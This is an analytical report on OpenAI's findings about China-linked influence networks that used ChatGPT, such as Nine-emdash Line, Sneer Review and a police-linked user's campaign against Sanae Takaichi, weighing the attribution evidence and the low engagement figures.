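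The operators got little response. Most of their posts on X received few or no likes or reposts, though a few did better. Some of the accounts had thousands of followers, who rarely reacted to anything, and OpenAI could not tell whether they were real. OpenAI graded the operation Category 2.

That grade does not cover the operators' repeated requests for code to collect user profiles, follower lists and other personal details from X and Bluesky. They also wanted help analyzing profiles for personal characteristics and links to organizations. OpenAI thought they might be sorting people into categories, but it did not report whose profiles they wanted or whether they ran the code. They could have used such data to choose an audience for their posts or to keep track of particular people.

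### Nine-emdash Line: Vietnam, Marcos and Hong Kong

OpenAI named Nine-emdash Line after the em dashes in its AI-generated posts and the nine-dash line, the boundary China uses to claim most of the South China Sea. Vietnam and the Philippines both reject that claim, and the operators targeted both countries. They generated English posts alleging that Vietnam was damaging the sea's environment, and others accusing the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, of taking drugs and manipulating elections. The posts about Vietnam were probably meant for Filipinos or an international audience rather than the Vietnamese, because they were in English.

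Some of the posts included a video that supposedly showed Marcos using drugs. OpenAI's models had not produced it, and the Philippine government had already denounced it as a deepfake or digitally altered. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes an X account in another network that, after OpenAI banned the Nine-emdash Line accounts, posted Marcos images they had shared, including one set into a cartoon. OpenAI did not consider this enough to link the two operations.

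The operators also requested large sets of comments in Cantonese for X and Instagram. Most attacked Hong Kong democracy campaigners, including Jimmy Lai, Nathan Law and Agnes Chow, as criminals or traitors. Others supported Hong Kong's national security laws.

In one case, the same operator wrote both sides of an argument on X. One account posted a comment accusing Lai and another activist, Jeffrey Ngo, of trying to whitewash themselves by obtaining asylum abroad. A second account replied that the two men had the courage to speak the truth. OpenAI called this unusual and did not explain it. The operator may have hoped that real people would join the argument, or may have confused two tasks. Every engagement with the original tweet came from the network's own accounts.

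To a lesser extent, the operators wrote about American issues such as fentanyl and immigration. They asked ChatGPT how to start a TikTok challenge and get other people to post under #MyImmigrantStory, a hashtag that had been popular for years. ChatGPT wrote a video script and recommended music and pictures, and OpenAI later found the content on TikTok. OpenAI gave no engagement figures for the video and did not report that anyone had taken up the challenge.

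The operators also used ChatGPT for research. They asked it for niche blogs and lightly regulated forums in Europe, America and Southeast Asia, and for lists of common Tibetan names. Operators in other cases had given such names to fake accounts. OpenAI noted that a search engine would have returned similar results, so ChatGPT probably made this research more convenient but didn't give the operators a new capability.

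OpenAI graded Nine-emdash Line Category 2. Most of its posts and accounts received little or no engagement, and often the only replies and reposts came from other accounts in the network. The accounts were also easy to spot because they had stock photographs or default usernames, and they reused hashtags and videos from earlier operations. The Philippine news site Philstar independently found some of them on X. Daily Tribune's *Virtual WPS warfare on X* (2025), which appears to cover the same activity, reports 71 accounts, most without followers, and almost 1,000 posts between November 2024 and June 2025, an average of about 14 per account.

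| Network | Main targets | Languages | Platforms | Response reported by OpenAI | Breakout grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneer Review (June 2025) | Reversed Front, Mahrang Baloch, the debate over USAID | English and Chinese, some Urdu | Mainly TikTok and X | 25,000 likes on two TikTok videos and about 10,000 views per main-account tweet, possibly fake | Low Category 3, if the figures are authentic |
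| VAGue Focus (June 2025) | Journalists, researchers and other potential sources | Mainly English | X and a company website | 17,000 followers on one account, probably compromised; limited success in getting replies | Low Category 2, for public posts only |
| Uncle Spam (June 2025) | Americans on both sides of the tariff debate | English | X and Bluesky | Few or no likes or reposts on most X posts | Category 2 |
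| Nine-emdash Line (October 2025) | Vietnam, President Marcos, Hong Kong democracy figures | English and Cantonese | Mainly X, also Instagram and TikTok | Little or none, often only from the network's own accounts | Category 2 |

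## How strong is the evidence about who ran the networks and how little they achieved?

OpenAI does not allow people in China to use ChatGPT, so operators there connect through VPNs, services that hide a user's location. OpenAI's investigators therefore have to infer where an account is from other clues. They have described the origin of the six networks in different terms.

| Network | OpenAI's wording | Main clues it published |
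|---|---|---|
| Spamouflage | A known China-origin operation | Earlier findings by Meta and the FBI; nothing on what tied the ChatGPT accounts to it |
| Uncle Spam | "China-origin" | A lead from Meta, which had reported on the same operation in 2022 |
| Sponsored Discontent | "Likely China-origin" | Chinese prompts, mainland business hours, a Chinese company in some bylines |
| Sneer Review | "Likely China-origin" | Mainly Chinese prompts, choice of targets, internal documents, one user's claim about their employer |
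| VAGue Focus | "Likely China-origin" | Chinese prompts, mainland business hours, Chinese characters on a website |
| Nine-emdash Line | "Potentially affiliated" with an operation from China | Resemblance to Spamouflage, reused videos |

None of these six phrases identifies an employer. OpenAI attached no probabilities to them, and they don't form a neat scale. For Nine-emdash Line, "potentially" literally concerns whether the ChatGPT accounts belonged to the operation, not whether the operation came from China. OpenAI's separate case page, *Operation "Nine–emdash Line"* (2025), uses both "linked to" in its summary line and "potentially affiliated" in the text below it.

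### What each clue is worth

A prompt in Chinese is evidence of the language someone works in, but it doesn't show where they are. In the June 2025 report that covered Sneer Review, OpenAI also described scammers who used ChatGPT in Chinese but probably worked from Cambodia. Still, prompts are better evidence than profiles or posts, because the networks' operators did not write them for the public and had little reason to fake their language.

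Activity during mainland Chinese business hours does not by itself show that a network was run from China, because Hong Kong, Taiwan, Singapore and the Philippines share the mainland's single time zone. Another influence operation in the June report came from a marketing company in the Philippines, and office hours alone could not have distinguished it from a Chinese one.

Operators can also learn to hide their working hours, and Uncle Spam's operators may have been trying to do so when they asked ChatGPT for the best times to post. If they scheduled their posts for American evenings, anyone watching X could no longer tell from the timing when they worked. Hiding their hours from OpenAI would be harder, because someone usually has to be at a keyboard to write the prompts. For Sponsored Discontent and VAGue Focus, OpenAI relied on when the ChatGPT accounts were active.

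Investigators found the Chinese for "contact us" in a menu on the English version of the website of Visionary Advisory Group, one of VAGue Focus's fake firms. That version had no other Chinese text. But the characters OpenAI printed are traditional ones, which people use mainly in Taiwan and Hong Kong. In February 2026, when the operators of a supposed Hong Kong consultancy wrote their prompts in simplified characters, OpenAI took this as a sign that they were really on the mainland. By the same reasoning, the traditional characters in the menu are slight evidence against a mainland origin. A website template could explain the menu text, though, and the prompts and working hours probably deserve more weight.

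Meta's lead on Uncle Spam is probably the best clue in the 2025 cases, because Meta had different data from OpenAI and the lead connected the ChatGPT accounts to an operation Meta already knew. This may be why OpenAI left out "likely". But OpenAI did not publish what Meta passed on, so readers have to trust both companies.

The only direct statement about an employer came from a Sneer Review user, who wrote in a prompt that they worked for the Chinese Propaganda Department. OpenAI had no independent evidence for this, and people sometimes invent jobs in prompts to get better answers. The network also used ChatGPT to write an essay, in the style of an official police document, on how public security staff should cultivate self-discipline and follow Xi Jinping's teachings on the rule of law. The Propaganda Department is a Communist Party body, while "public security" means the police, so the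 two clues suggest different employers. A contractor with several government clients might have produced both, but this is a guess.

Sneer Review's targets are stronger evidence of a Chinese origin than either document. Few people outside the Chinese government and its supporters would probably want to attack both a Taiwanese board game and a Baloch activist. But those supporters could include a company hoping for government work, so the targets are weaker evidence of who paid.

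### Why OpenAI did not call Sponsored Discontent Spamouflage

Sponsored Discontent's attacks on Cai Xia resembled Spamouflage's from 2024. OpenAI acknowledged that it might have concluded from this evidence alone that the two were probably linked. But the same ChatGPT accounts had also produced the Spanish articles for Latin American news sites, which did not fit Spamouflage's known activity, and OpenAI gave the network its own name.

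This was cautious, but the articles don't rule Spamouflage out. A large operation can start doing something new, or one of its teams can take on another job. In 2024 OpenAI kept the comments praising a minister's visit to Uzbekistan under the Spamouflage label, even though the operation wasn't known to have posted about that subject before.

This case shows that labels based only on posts can be unreliable. A researcher who saw only the tweets could reasonably have attributed them to Spamouflage, so some of what other researchers call Spamouflage may be the work of separate teams with the same targets. OpenAI was similarly careful not to group Nine-emdash Line with Spamouflage. The two networks' accounts were similar, and some of Nine-emdash Line's videos had appeared in an earlier operation that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, had described. But OpenAI found no technical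 links between them.

### A police-linked user's status reports

OpenAI published its strongest evidence of police involvement in February 2026, when it announced that it had banned a ChatGPT account linked to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement. This person mostly used ChatGPT to edit status reports on "cyber special operations", their term for covert influence work and harassment aimed at critics of the Communist Party.

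In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister and had criticized human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The plan included posting negative comments about her, sending complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts posing as foreign residents, accusing her of far-right sympathies, and stirring up anger over American tariffs. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user returned with a status report, clearly on the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

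The status report listed hashtags, including an unusual Japanese phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators searched for the phrase and found it on X, the art site Pixiv and the blogging site Blogspot, beside memes on the themes in the report. Many of the accounts were created in late October. One X account used the hashtag in November. Its only earlier activity was nine replies in January to a tweet by Li Ying, a dissident known as Teacher Li. The ChatGPT user also described harassing Li.

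A second match connects the user to Spamouflage. The user described a website that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents, and referred to the site as a "pro-Japan exhibition hall". The same words appear in the logo of revealscum.com, the site whose code Spamouflage's operators had debugged with ChatGPT in 2023. Any visitor to the site could have read the logo, so the match does not prove that the user helped build it. But someone with no connection to the site would have had little reason to claim it in an internal report.

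Other matches are weaker. The user described spreading false news that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, with a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone. Such material circulated in August 2023, but Voice of America's Chinese service reported on it that October, so the user could have learned of it from the news.

The user also claimed that 300 operators in their province worked on influence operations, and referred to equivalent teams elsewhere. From this OpenAI inferred a national staff of "at least hundreds". That estimate is modest, but it relies on reports that someone was polishing, probably for superiors, and their writers have reason to make their unit look busy. OpenAI also did not publish its evidence linking the user to law enforcement. Meta likewise did not publish its evidence when it linked Spamouflage to the police in 2023.

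### Contractors and the June 2026 campaigns

Two further campaigns show why a network run from China should not be assumed to be run by the Chinese state. The first was Data Center Bandwagon. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that its operators were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company working for provincial government clients. They posed as Americans and complained on X that data centers were raising household electricity bills. They also asked ChatGPT to write insults against Teacher Li, but it refused.

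OpenAI did not name the company or its clients, or explain how it had identified them. If OpenAI is right, the operators were not state employees, but government money may have paid for their work. The operators of Sponsored Discontent could have worked under a similar arrangement.

The second campaign, Tech and Tariffs, produced cartoons of President Trump and short comments accusing the United States of seeking technological dominance. Its users also asked for assessments of protests, petitioners, traffic enforcement and "police-related incidents". OpenAI thought this vocabulary was typical of people associated with China's public security system, but could not establish which institution the users belonged to. A contractor that monitored public opinion for the police would presumably use the same terms.

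OpenAI's treatment of two possible links to Tech and Tariffs gives some idea of its standards. It did not consider shared images of President Marcos enough to connect the campaign to Nine-emdash Line, which seems right because anyone can copy an image from X. But it judged that a set of accounts falsely claiming a leak of ChatGPT user data was likely part of the same X network as Tech and Tariffs. Those accounts had repeatedly interacted with the campaign's accounts, and both groups had quoted the same tweet by an unrelated user within a few hours. Repeated contact is better evidence than a shared picture, though it does not show who ran the network.

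### How reliable are the low engagement figures?

The February user's reports offer a rare check on OpenAI's finding that these operations reach few people, because the numbers come from the operators' side, which would be unlikely to understate its own success. According to OpenAI, the user recorded that their unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or less than 0.3 percent, got more than 300 shares or comments.

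Under that threshold, though, a post with 299 comments counts the same as a post with none. If each of the other 49,850 or so posts had drawn ten comments from real people, the total would be almost half a million and the published figure would not change. The count also leaves out views and likes. It may also overstate engagement, since operators often comment on their own posts and OpenAI did not report how many of the shares and comments were authentic.

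The posts OpenAI found for itself suggest that the campaign achieved little. No video it checked on the anti-Takaichi YouTube channel had more than four views, and the most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108. But investigators can only count what is still online. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days, and the engagement on their posts disappeared with them. Some operations also failed partly because platforms removed their accounts early, so their figures can't show how they would have done if left alone.

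OpenAI has corrected at least one grade. It originally placed the Russian network Stop News in Category 3 of the Breakout Scale because of its apparent partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM, the French government service that tracks foreign interference online, and other researchers later found that the operators had probably exploited technical flaws to add material to the sites without the owners' knowledge. OpenAI lowered the grade to Category 2 in October 2025.

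A larger problem is that some of the February user's tactics were never meant to attract an audience. The user described provoking the dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filing thousands of complaints about his replies. A false complaint gets no likes or shares, but it can make the target lose an account. On 29 November 2025, OpenAI found that X had restricted Hui's account and that searches for his name returned accounts impersonating him. OpenAI could not confirm that the complaints had caused the restriction.

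The user also claimed that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up entirely. OpenAI could not verify this, but urged readers not to dismiss such claims. Hui, Teacher Li and another target were still active on X at the end of November, so the harassment had not silenced everyone. Testing the claim properly would require interviews with the targets, including any who had stopped posting, and OpenAI's case study contains none.

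Reach is just as poor a measure of intelligence gathering, which seems to have been VAGue Focus's main purpose. OpenAI could not determine whether anyone gave the operators any information.

### Objections to OpenAI's reporting

Much of this evidence comes only from OpenAI. Outsiders can't read the prompts, so they can't check which posts ChatGPT wrote. They can check some public traces, such as the Spanish articles, the hashtags and the website logo. These support the claim that an operation took place, but they usually reveal much less about who ran it.

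Nine-emdash Line has the best outside confirmation. In August 2025, before OpenAI published the case, the Philippine Star reported on a group of X accounts that attacked Vietnam over the South China Sea. According to the Daily Tribune, an Indian forensics firm named Thinkfi had collected more than 3,000 posts, and the Star picked out those that recycled the same scripts. Accounts posted identical messages within seconds or minutes of each other, and many of the messages had tabs instead of spaces. OpenAI later identified these accounts as a subset of its network and noted that they had kept operating after it banned the ChatGPT accounts. The Star's work independently confirms that somebody was coordinating the posts, but the Tribune's summary does not identify who it was.

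Platform suspensions provide similar support. X had already suspended many of the Nine-emdash Line accounts when OpenAI published its report, and in 2026 it suspended accounts linked to Tech and Tariffs independently of OpenAI's assessment. PressOnePH's *X suspends 24 out of 25 Chinese-named accounts* describes another group of accounts that spread the fake video of President Marcos taking drugs, although nobody has shown that the group belonged to Nine-emdash Line. A suspension suggests that X also thought something was wrong with an account, but it doesn't establish that the owner was in China.

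A second objection is that OpenAI sees only the use of its own models. The February user mentioned experiments with DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that an organization can run on its own computers, and the anti-Takaichi posts did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. Careful operators have good reason to avoid an American company that blocks their country and publishes reports on influence operations, so OpenAI's cases may overrepresent careless ones. Reports from other AI companies can fill some of the gap, but those companies can't see what people do with a model on a private machine either.

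Most of the published criticism concerns OpenAI's stake in the policy debate. The company needs data centers, and in June 2026 it accused Chinese operators of stirring up opposition to them. Parts of the industry were already making broader claims. Days earlier, Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) had reported the response from critics of data centers, who said companies were using China as a "bogeyman" to distract from real local opposition. Darren Linvill, who co-leads a Clemson University group that tracks foreign influence campaigns, said "We haven't found much" when asked about signs of a coordinated Chinese effort, according to WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*.

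In PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT*, Joshua Wolens asked whether campaigns that had achieved almost nothing mattered. He argued that politicians who favor data centers would use such reports to blame foreigners for opposition to the centers, whatever the reports concluded.

Nimmo answered part of this by telling reporters that "the debate existed already" and that the operation was trying to interfere in it, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate*. OpenAI also said it had found no meaningful spread beyond the operators' own accounts. A company that simply wanted to discredit its opponents would have had reason to claim more. But OpenAI also has an interest in low figures, because a successful propaganda campaign written with ChatGPT would be embarrassing. Since OpenAI could benefit from either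 higher or lower figures, its commercial interests are a poor guide to whether a particular finding is wrong.

The Chinese embassy in Washington did not address the evidence, saying only that it was not familiar with OpenAI's research but opposed "any groundless attacks or smears against China", according to a Reuters story published by the South China Morning Post as *Chinese propagandists stoking dissent over Trump tariffs, data centres* (2026).
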